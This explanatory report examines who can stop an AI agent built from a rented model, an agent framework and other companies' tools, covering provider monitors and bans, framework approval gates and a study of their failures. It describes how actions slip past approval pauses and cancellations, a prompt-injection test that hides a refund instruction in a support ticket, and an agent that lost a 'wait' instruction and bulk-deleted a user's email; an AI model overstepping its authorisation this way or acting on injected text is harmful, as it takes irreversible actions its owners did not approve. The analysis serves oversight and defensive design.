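# Who can halt an AI agent when its tools run on other companies' systems

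## The parts of an agent and what it means to stop one

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent searches databases, edits files, sends emails and pays bills, often taking many steps between one human instruction and the next. Typically a business rents the model from one company, downloads the program that drives it, and connects both to payment, email or delivery services that other companies run. Each of these companies can stop some of what the agent does. Whether any one of them can stop the whole agent depends on where each part runs and on what the person giving the order means by "stop", which can refer to at least five different operations.

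### The parties, and a refund agent

In an invented example, an online kitchen goods retailer uses an agent to handle returns. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, refunds the customer's card and arranges a collection. The retailer buys access to a model and runs an open-source framework on a rented cloud machine. The agent issues refunds through a payment company's tool. It hands each return to a warehouse company's agent, which books a courier and inspects the returned item.

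| Role | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work; the agent acts on its behalf | The retailer |
| Model provider | Runs the AI model and answers requests to it | The company that sells the retailer access to a model |
| Agent framework | Sends prompts to the model, reads its replies and carries out the actions it asks for | Open-source software in the retailer's cloud account |
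| Identity provider | Issues and withdraws the credentials that the agent uses | A login service to which the retailer subscribes |
| Tool host | Runs a tool that the agent uses | The payment company (and, for collections, the warehouse company) |
| Infrastructure host | Supplies the machines or network under the agent or its tools | The cloud company |

Unlike the other parts, the framework is a program rather than a company. Its developers publish the code, and whoever runs a copy controls that copy.

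*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, traces much of the difficulty with agents to this division of labour, in which each role may belong to a different entity. Here a customer asks for the task, the model chooses the action, the framework holds the credentials and the payment company receives the request. The review also ranks the parties by authority, with the human user at the top, the deployer next and the tools at the bottom, but warns against reading that ranking as a map of the network. The warning matters for halting an agent because the retailer ranks near the top, but the machine that moves the money belongs to the payment company.

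### One tool call, from instruction to effect

The framework receives the customer's message about the kettle first. It puts the message into a prompt with a list of the available tools, including each tool's name, description and required input format, and sends the prompt to the model provider. The model replies only with text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To request a tool, the model returns a *tool call*, a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments (here a refund tool, an order number and £40), along with a code indicating that the model has paused for a tool. One reply can contain several tool calls. No money moves unless the framework acts on the reply.

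Next the framework either carries out the request or blocks it. It may apply rules that the retailer wrote, or show the request to a member of staff and wait for a decision. If it goes ahead, it attaches an *access token* and sends the request to the payment company. The token is a digital pass, usually limited in time and scope, that the identity provider issued earlier.

Many agents send such requests in a common format, the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP). Anthropic launched it in November 2024 to let its desktop app reach local files and simple tools (Olvera, 2025, *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*), and OpenAI and Microsoft adopted it. By the maintainers' count, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month by July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release notes). Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436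 agent tools in public MCP repositories, dating from November 2024 to February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) uses "host" for the application on the agent's side, which handles the user's consent, and "server" for the program that offers the tools. A tool host is therefore a party that runs an MCP server, not the MCP "host". Since the version of 28 July 2026, the protocol has had no sessions. Each request carries its own protocol details and credentials, and the protocol itself does not link one request to the next, so nobody can end an agent's dealings with a tool by closing a session. A payment company that wants to keep the agent out has to refuse its requests as they arrive.

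Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a server to check the inputs of every call, apply access controls and limit the rate of calls. The payment company's server may also reply that it needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, before it can continue. The framework then has to resend the call with the user's answer attached. The rules on the agent's side are weaker. There "should" always be a human who can deny a tool call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason, unlike "must", which is binding.

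The payment company now executes the refund, which at some moment passes the *commit point*, after which the party that began the action can no longer withdraw it. That point varies between payment companies, and at Stripe, one of the large ones, it can come early. Stripe's support page *Canceling a refund* gives users "a very short window" to cancel after sending a refund, and they must cancel card refunds by hand from a web dashboard. Stripe's *Cancel a refund* limits cancellation by software to refunds that still await some action from the customer. An agent that sends a card refund through Stripe's programming interface therefore cannot cancel it through that interface.

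In the last step, the payment company replies with success or an error. The framework adds this reply to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This cycle, which programmers call the *loop*, repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. Between sending a request and receiving the reply, the framework cannot determine whether the refund has passed the commit point.

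### Where the parts run

The retailer runs the framework on machines it controls and calls tools that run elsewhere. This is one of five common arrangements, and a tool call takes a different path in each.

A deployer can run the whole agent on its own machines, including an open-weight model (one whose files anyone may download and run), the framework, and the tools, which MCP allows to run as local processes. Switching off those machines then halts the agent, but not any message it has already sent. Probably few commercial agents fit this description exactly, because a tool that runs locally often calls an outside service.

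When the agent's framework runs locally and its tools are remote, every tool call passes through the deployer's own software, where the deployer can refuse it. This kind of control is still the norm on at least one large platform. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool-use traffic is calls to tools that customers define and execute in their own code.

A model provider can also call remote tools from its own servers. OpenAI offers this in its Responses API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests to its models. With each request, the developer names an MCP server and supplies an access token if the server requires one. OpenAI's systems then contact the server, collect the result and feed it to the model, repeating this within a single request if the model calls for it. By default, OpenAI asks the developer to approve each call before making it. A single setting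 turns approvals off, and the developer then learns of a call from the record returned with the response. Anthropic's *MCP connector* works similarly; the customer fetches and renews the token and can disable individual tools. If the retailer switched to this arrangement, the request to refund the kettle would go straight from the model provider to the payment company, without passing through the retailer's framework.

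Delegating work to another company's agent leaves the deployer with less control. The main standard for this is *Agent2Agent*, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August. An agent that accepts work publishes an *agent card*, a file listing its skills, address and login requirements. Another agent, the client, sends it a message, and work that takes a while becomes a *task* with an identifier and a state, such as working, waiting for input, completed or canceled. According to Ghumare, A2A treats the agent doing the work as opaque and doesn't show the client its tools, memory, model or plan.

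*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) uses a restaurant to illustrate the difference between the two standards. The restaurant's manager agent checks its stock through MCP and orders a missing ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A, and the supplier's agent "owns its execution". The refund agent has the same relationship with the warehouse agent, which may call on couriers, a second model provider and perhaps other agents that the retailer has never heard of.

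When a vendor hosts the whole agent, the deployer no longer runs the loop. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes one such service, still in beta in November 2026. Anthropic runs the loop and stores the history. Sessions can last for hours and can start on a schedule with nobody present. The customer steers or interrupts the agent by sending it messages. OpenAI sells a comparable service, the Agents API, whose agents can also split work among subagents. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, OpenAI's servers connect to remote tools unless the customer chooses otherwise, and they can take credentials from a vault that the customer fills in advance.

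Both vendors let customers supply the *sandbox*, the separate computing environment where the agent runs commands. The commands then run on the customer's machines, but the loop still runs on the vendor's. If a retailer shut down its own sandbox, the agent would lose its files and command line, but the vendor's servers could still call the payment company.

### Five meanings of "stop"

Suppose a member of the retailer's staff notices the agent refunding orders that nobody has returned, and tells a colleague to stop it. The colleague might do any of these:

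1. End the model's output. The model stops writing in the middle of a reply, and a tool call that it has not finished writing goes nowhere. Calls that the framework has already sent are unaffected.
2. End the loop. The framework sends no more prompts and starts no more tools. The payment company carries on with any refund it has in hand, and so does the warehouse agent, which has a loop of its own. Things that the agent created on other systems can also outlast it: the Model Context Protocol guidance for tool designers has the example of a shopping basket that expires only after 24 hours of inactivity.
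3. Refuse the next action. Somebody in the path of a tool call turns it away before it takes effect. That could be the framework, a person at an approval prompt, an identity provider that declines to issue a token, the payment company, or a network company in between.
4. Cancel work that a tool host has accepted. The retailer can ask the warehouse agent to drop a collection, but this is *cooperative cancellation*: the receiver decides whether and when to honour the request. Under A2A a request to cancel a finished task simply returns an error, as Ghumare notes.
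5. Undo an effect. Once the money has gone, the retailer can only try to get it back, and that is a new action with its own costs and its own chance of failure. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* shows the difference for ordinary payments: cancelling one before completion is free, whereas refunding it afterwards may incur a fee, and Stripe keeps the processing fees from the original transaction.

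Ending the output, ending the loop and cancelling accepted work are all forms of *interruption*, because they act on something that has already begun. An interruption that reaches the payment company after the commit point cannot prevent that refund. Refusing the next action is a *veto*. It leaves nothing to follow up or repair, but whoever holds it must be able to intercept the call and judge it immediately, with whatever information they have.

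Giving a human a veto also slows down every harmless call. OpenAI says a developer might skip approvals for a trusted server to reduce latency. A retailer with thousands of returns a day would be tempted to skip them for small refunds, and would then have to rely on interruption to stop any that staff hadn't reviewed.

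## What the model provider can stop

A model provider can withhold the model's next reply, and an agent that receives no reply soon stops acting. Work that the agent's earlier tool calls started will continue, and the provider cannot recall a refund or cancel a courier. The provider can stop the agent more directly only if it also runs the agent's loop or calls the tools itself.

### Ending one response

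At the smallest scale, a provider can stop a single reply, usually at the deployer's request. A framework waiting for an ordinary reply from OpenAI can end it by closing the connection. OpenAI also offers background responses, for tasks that take the model several minutes, and these keep running if the connection drops. To end one, the framework has to send a separate command with the response's identifier. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* limits that command to background responses. A retailer that shuts down its own server without sending this command may therefore leave a model running at OpenAI, and if the request included remote tools, the model could presumably keep using them.

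After a cancellation, the framework receives the status "cancelled", but the response may still run to completion. In *Unexpected behavior in background Responses API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Jha (2025) described cancelling a long response within a second of starting it. The status was "cancelled" at first, but a few minutes later it had changed to "completed", with the full text attached. This is one developer's experience from July 2025, and the fault may have been fixed long ago, but it is a reason to check the status more than once.

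### Refusing a request

Providers also run *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs, such as help with malware or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a framework whose request trips a classifier gets a successful response with "refusal" listed as the reason the model stopped. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that monitoring that tracks only error rates will miss these refusals, so a retailer that counts errors might not notice that its agent had stopped working. Google's Gemini API, as documented in 2025, also reported a blocked answer in an otherwise normal response. OpenAI instead returns an error for the cybersecurity requests it blocks.

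A refusal can arrive halfway through a reply. Anthropic advises developers to discard whatever came before it, but a framework that starts each tool as soon as the model requests it may already have contacted the payment company. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company avoids this for some users by holding back the whole reply while it runs further checks. If the reply fails them, the framework receives none of it, including any tool calls.

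These classifiers look for misuse, so they would probably not flag a refund agent that has misread its instructions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a separate system that checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when it takes a consequential action, such as deleting data or sending sensitive data elsewhere. If the monitor finds a possible problem, OpenAI can block the conversation. The framework then receives a distinct error code, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume.

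The monitor does not hold up the agent's actions while it checks them, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI therefore relies partly on the developer's software to stop the agent. It asks developers to make that software send no further actions once the error arrives, and not to retry automatically. OpenAI can block a conversation only if the developer uses one of three features that let it recognise when a new request continues an earlier one. Without them, OpenAI still monitors requests to its Responses API but can only send an alert. The monitor does not cover OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. An alert marked "paused" confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, and OpenAI tells developers to check their own records to find out whether the agent stopped.

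### Interrupting a hosted session

When the provider runs the agent's loop, it can end the loop as well as the current reply. On Anthropic's hosted service, the customer does this by sending an interrupt. The command returns once the interrupt is queued, before the agent stops. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, a reply in progress ends immediately, but tool calls still running can delay the interrupt, and the session's status remains "running" until it applies. The session then goes idle and reports the same reason as it does after a normal turn. In a session with several agents, the interrupt reaches all of them unless the customer names one thread.

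It doesn't end *workflow runs*, which are jobs that an agent starts and that can continue while the main conversation is idle. To end these, Anthropic's *Session operations* advises the customer to send a message asking the agent to stop them, or to wait. This is cooperative cancellation inside the provider's own product, and it relies on the model that the customer is trying to stop. Deleting the session is not a dependable alternative. Anthropic refuses to delete a running session, and if the session is idle but a workflow run is open, the deletion may fail, or it may succeed without the customer getting a report of how the run ended.

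A spending limit seems to be a more reliable way to stop an agent, because it pauses workflow runs too. A customer can lower the limit to just above what the session has already cost. This works only if the session had a limit from the start, since Anthropic doesn't allow customers to add one later.

OpenAI gives customers of its hosted agents two options: cancel the current turn and keep the conversation, or delete the session.

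### Suspending an account

A provider can also refuse all requests from one customer. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It can also block a single end user if the deployer labels each request with a code for the user who made it. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock such a code.

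Deployers that send no codes to identify their users risk having all of them cut off because of one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that, for models the company rates as highly capable at hacking, it may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation if it cannot tell the users apart. The retailer could, in principle, lose its agent because one shopper typed hacking requests into the returns chat.

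After a suspension, the framework gets an error on every request it sends to the model, but it keeps running and may keep retrying. Its access token for the payment company still works. The warehouse agent also keeps running, since it probably has an account with another provider.

Anthropic reported the best-known use of this power in November 2025. In mid-September, it had detected an espionage campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. The bans ended the attackers' access to Claude without affecting Anthropic's other customers. The bans could not recover stolen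 data, and only the victims could close the openings that the attackers had made in the victims' systems.

### Withdrawing a model: June 2026

A provider's broadest way to stop agents is to withdraw a model from everyone. Providers routinely retire old models, normally with time for customers to prepare. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026), which sells the coding assistant Copilot, announced that it would drop six models on 1 September and named a replacement for each. But seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models within hours.

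On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night. A source at Anthropic said the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

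Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stayed up until a written order came. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control that barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The suspension appeared on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Axios reported that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half hours after the order. Switching off the models probably takes much less time, since executives were also talking to officials after they learned that the controls were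 coming.

Some users reached Fable through companies other than Anthropic, so those companies had to act too. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region, according to an Amazon notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout Copilot the same day. *Duo* (2026), an incident record from GitLab, another customer, describes sustained errors in GitLab's coding assistant, which kept offering Fable after the model was no longer available. Engineers removed Fable from the menu, and users had to select another model manually. Older Claude models kept working throughout.

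Agents fared worse than chat users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies raced to swap in rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. A refund agent frozen this way might have paid a customer back without booking the collection. The provider's stop would not finish the job or reverse the payment.

The withdrawal probably did little to remove the capability that worried the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government had overreacted to the report.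 A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own products and then on other companies' clouds. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, points out that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged reopening, in which each step depends on evidence.

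In 2025 Anthropic took ten days to remove one group of attackers, but it disturbed hardly anyone else because it could identify the attackers' accounts by their activity. In June 2026 it cut off every user in an evening, though most were not suspected of anything, because it could not link accounts to nationalities. An order that sorts users by something the provider doesn't record is likely to affect all of them.

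### Where the provider's stop does not reach

Withholding replies halts an agent only if it cannot get them elsewhere, and many frameworks can switch to another model. Each request carries the whole conversation, so the framework can send the next one to a different model. Anthropic lets developers set an option that passes a refused request to another Claude model within the same call, and it then sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Routing services such as OpenRouter can pass a failed request to a different company's model. The retailer wants this after an ordinary outage, but switching models after a safety stop can restart the agent with its history and credentials intact, unless the developer has programmed the framework to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

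Switching models partway through a streamed reply can also cause an action to be repeated. When Anthropic's service makes such a switch, it passes on only the text written so far, and Anthropic instructs developers to remove the first model's requests for their own tools from the conversation. If the framework had already sent one of those requests, such as one for a refund, the second model would have no record of it and might request the refund again.

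The provider cannot stop an agent when the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The company that trained the model can stop distributing it but cannot disable the copies others already have. Moving to such a model may not take much work, because programs that serve open-weight models often imitate the large providers' interfaces. mistral.rs' *Use the OpenAI Responses API* describes one such program, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format and has its own command for cancelling a background response. The command works much as OpenAI's does, but the deployer controls it.

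The third case, a proprietary model installed in a customer's own environment, came before the US courts in 2026. Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over the company's usage policies, which rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It argued in a court filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, that Anthropic might disable its model, or alter the model's behaviour beforehand, if it felt the military was crossing the company's "red lines".

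Anthropic denied that it could sabotage its AI tools during a war. Its executive Thiyagu Ramasamy told the court that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'", as quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). The company said its staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model during an operation, and could not see what users typed. It said updates needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider. In April the company repeated its denial to a federal appeals court, and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that it also argued that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

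These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ramasamy's statement concerns an installed model, whereas the department partly feared that Anthropic would change the model before delivery. Testing and approval reduce that risk, but it is hard to prove by testing that a model will never behave differently in some rare situation. The public evidence on whether the vendor can switch off an installed model favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic itself. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, a later ruling in Anthropic's favour protected a company's right to criticise the government without losing federal business, but left open whether a private company can tell the military how to fight.

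If Anthropic's account is right, it could not stop a military agent built on Claude, so the customer or its cloud provider would have to. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, but the installed one would keep working.

### Whether providers should have a veto

The main argument for letting providers stop agents is that they see activity across many customers. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers broke their work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Each victim could see only the attack on itself, but Anthropic could compare requests and accounts to find the operation behind them.

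A provider can see such patterns only if it keeps and examines what its customers send. With Fable 5, Anthropic required that customer data be retained for 30 days so that it could study and close jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that the policy had real downsides with customers. OpenAI has agreed to retain no data from some businesses. When its monitor flags one of these businesses' agents, the alert may not include a reason, and the business has to work out what went wrong from its own records.

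Providers can also stop an agent by mistake. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it set a wider safety margin for Fable than for any earlier model. A false alarm is annoying in a chat, but it can interrupt an agent halfway through a chain of actions, and somebody then has to find out which ones took effect.

Hidden intervention is harder to defend than an open refusal. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, the day after Fable's release, the company reversed a policy of covertly limiting what the model could do. AI researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage". A framework can respond to an open refusal by pausing or calling for help. But if the provider quietly weakens the model's answers, the framework will carry out worse decisions with the same credentials,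 and the deployer will have no reason to step in. Anthropic's current fallback system names the model that produced each response.

The June withdrawal illustrates another objection, which is that a provider able to stop everyone can be pressured into doing so, and businesses that did nothing wrong then lose their agents without warning. This is a good reason to prefer narrow stops, such as blocking one conversation or one user, and to keep a second model ready for harmless work. It does less to justify denying providers a veto, because only the provider could connect the accounts behind the 2025 attacks.

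A model provider's ability to stop an agent gives little protection to a retailer whose agent is refunding kettles that customers never returned. The provider sees a polite complaint, an order number and a request to refund £40, and it would see the same if the refund were correct. The retailer and the warehouse have the records that would show whether the kettle was returned.

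## What the agent framework and its user can stop

If a retailer's records show that a customer never returned a kettle, the retailer can stop the refund in its own agent framework, as long as that framework calls the payment company's tool. Most frameworks have controls for this, but they stop less than their names suggest.

### Approval gates, cancellation and timeouts

An *approval gate* gives the user a veto by pausing the agent before a sensitive action, such as a refund, until a person approves or rejects it. *Cancellation* and *timeouts* are forms of interruption. Cancellation ends a run (one execution of the agent's task) that is already under way, and a timeout ends a run or a single tool call that has taken too long.

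*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) lists four guarantees that users assume these controls provide. While a person is deciding, nothing that needs approval takes effect. A rejected action never takes effect. An approved action takes effect only once, even though the run paused and resumed. After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect. Khan defines an action as taking effect when it passes its commit point, for example when a tool hands an email off for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. Work before that point, such as asking a gate for permission, doesn't count.

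No framework has a formal specification that states this promise. Khan, an independent researcher, inferred it from the names of the controls, practitioners' advice and the frameworks' documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes the approval feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". The graph is the whole program of connected steps, so a developer could reasonably expect the whole agent to pause.

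### Six frameworks under test

In July 2026 Khan reported tests of the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. For each framework, Khan wrote the smallest program that could break a given part of the promise, and decided in advance what would count as a failure. The programs contained no language model, because the controls belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. Each "action" was an entry in a log, which recorded when the action happened and how many times.

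All six frameworks failed at least one test:

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Cancelled action still takes effect | Action completes after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
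| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before execution | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action completes |

The most serious failure occurs during an approval pause, when an agent has requested two actions at once. Suppose one model reply contains two tool calls, a £40 refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. If a manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told that it is coming. Khan calls this a *sibling leak* because both actions belong to the same step. It occurred in every framework that has an approval gate. CrewAI has no such gate, because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

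The gate does hold back the actions that come directly after it. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph programs, each with one gate, and recorded which actions ran during the pause. All 363 actions that came after the gate waited for the decision, as did all 331 parallel actions that belonged to a later step. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by putting every sensitive action after a gate, or by making the agent take one action at a time, which is slower.

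When LangGraph resumes after an approval, it runs the paused step again from the beginning, so a step that sent an email before asking for approval will send it twice. LangGraph's documentation warns of this. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid the problem by saving completed work.

Whether a cancellation works depends partly on how the tool is written. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control, but not one that is busy in a separate thread. In the second case, the framework reports that it has cancelled the run while the tool keeps running. Khan found that in JavaScript, even tools that regularly hand back control kept running. The user couldn't tell from the cancel button which kind of tool was running.

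Timeouts fail for similar reasons, though the frameworks differ most in how they handle them. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not let a developer attach its timeout to a tool that it cannot cancel, which is inconvenient but prevents misleading timeouts. A misleading timeout could cost the retailer money, because if staff see that a refund has timed out and pay the customer by hand, the original refund may still go through.

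### From test programs to live models

The test programs show that these failures can happen. The frequency of the sibling leak depends on how often models request actions in parallel, so Khan also connected real models to LangGraph. Khan ran each of four models 300 times across three tasks that were especially likely to trigger the leak. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took effect while the program was waiting for a person's decision.

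GPT-4o accounted for 133 of the leaks, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. DeepSeek's model had none because it never requested the actions together. Whenever a model did request them together, the action ran during the pause. Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on two other frameworks and got 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js. The action was complete before the framework returned control to anyone who could reject it, so a quicker manager would not have helped.

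The figure of 215 needs care, however. Khan's program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action ran in parallel with the request instead of waiting for approval. A defender of LangGraph could say that the developer failed to make the action depend on approval. Khan replies that an operator who requires approval before a refund expects no refund until they agree, and shouldn't need to know how the framework schedules its branches. Both points seem fair, and Khan leaves it to the maintainers to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or a design choice.

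The tasks were also Khan's own. Across a wider set of ten, GPT-4o combined a consequential action with a harmless one in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. On a benchmark other researchers built from retail and airline customer service, both models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 replies containing an action that would need approval also contained a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into a single reply in 9 of 52 cases, while Claude never did.

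But that caution may disappear when a job naturally has two parts. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs of this kind, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. A return also has two parts, since the refund agent has to pay the customer and book a courier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine actions more or less often.

An attacker can also provoke the leak, which matters to any retailer whose agent reads messages from strangers. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund went through during the approval pause in all 121 of those runs.

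There is less evidence from real use. Khan found thirteen public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex run that continued after its user cancelled it. None describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it, although people may not notice when this happens. The study leaves out hosted agents, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI run, because outsiders cannot install test programs inside them. Their approval gates might be better or worse than those the study covers.

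### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. The developer adds about twenty lines of code around the tools so that each one must send SoundGate a request before it acts. The request identifies the run and the action and indicates whether a person must approve it. SoundGate blocks the action if somebody has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. Otherwise it holds the action for approval or releases it. The tool contacts the outside service only after a release.

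The framework may still resume too early or leave a cancelled thread running, but SoundGate refuses that thread's attempt to issue a refund. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, none leaked. In a small check on the customer service benchmark, SoundGate released all twenty legitimate actions and added about a thousandth of a second to each. Khan designed both the tests and the remedy, so an independent trial would be useful.

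Switching to a more reliable framework would solve only part of the problem. Khan also tested Temporal, which records each completed step so that a program can recover from a crash. Temporal did not repeat actions when it resumed, but parallel actions still ran during an approval pause, and some cancelled or timed-out actions still took effect. Nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that waiting in one branch will pause the others, so Khan doesn't count the parallel actions as a departure from documented behavior.

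SoundGate protects only the tools that consult it, so any tool the developer forgets to connect can act freely. Khan addresses this by having the operating system block tools from contacting anything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool that tries to issue a refund then gets an error. If SoundGate goes down, tools must refuse to act, so an outage stops the agent's consequential work.

Once SoundGate has released a refund and the payment company has the request, SoundGate cannot recall it. Khan describes SoundGate as "an admission barrier, not a transaction manager". When money is first reserved on the customer's card and captured later, the user has a second chance to stop the payment because SoundGate can hold the capture. The reservation still stands until somebody asks the payment company to cancel it, and whether the cancellation succeeds depends on that company. SoundGate also cannot intercept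 a call that never passes through the retailer's tools, such as one a model provider makes from its own servers or one the warehouse's agent makes to a courier.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue more generally for enforcement outside the agent's own process, because a check inside it can fail along with the agent, and the same team usually changes both under the same deadlines. Their company, Aurite AI, has built a system that checks a kill switch before authorising each action. An operator who flips the switch stops the agent at its next action, without waiting for its credentials to expire. The paper explains the design but does not measure how well it works.

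### How often people intervene

These controls matter only if somebody uses them. The best public data on whether people do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned approvals off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

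Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction.

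Most interruptions were routine. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic used Claude to sort these cases. The figures cover one product used mainly by programmers, who can usually test the agent's work and undo it, whereas a wrong refund is harder to reverse.

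Anthropic argues from these results that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require human approval for every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a rule, but the argument is plausible because people who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading the requests. Cancellation would then matter much more, because a user who no longer approves each action relies on a cancel button that, in many of Khan's tests, did not stop the action in progress.

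It also assumes the user is watching. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran more than 45 minutes. A later Anthropic study, with data up to April 2026, puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Few people could watch an agent closely for that long.

### An owner who could not stop her agent

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, was paying attention when her agent went wrong in February 2026, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people install on their own computers and control through chat apps. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox.

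Her real inbox was much larger. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, its size triggered *compaction*, in which a framework shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. The agent lost the instruction to wait in the process and began deleting old email in bulk.

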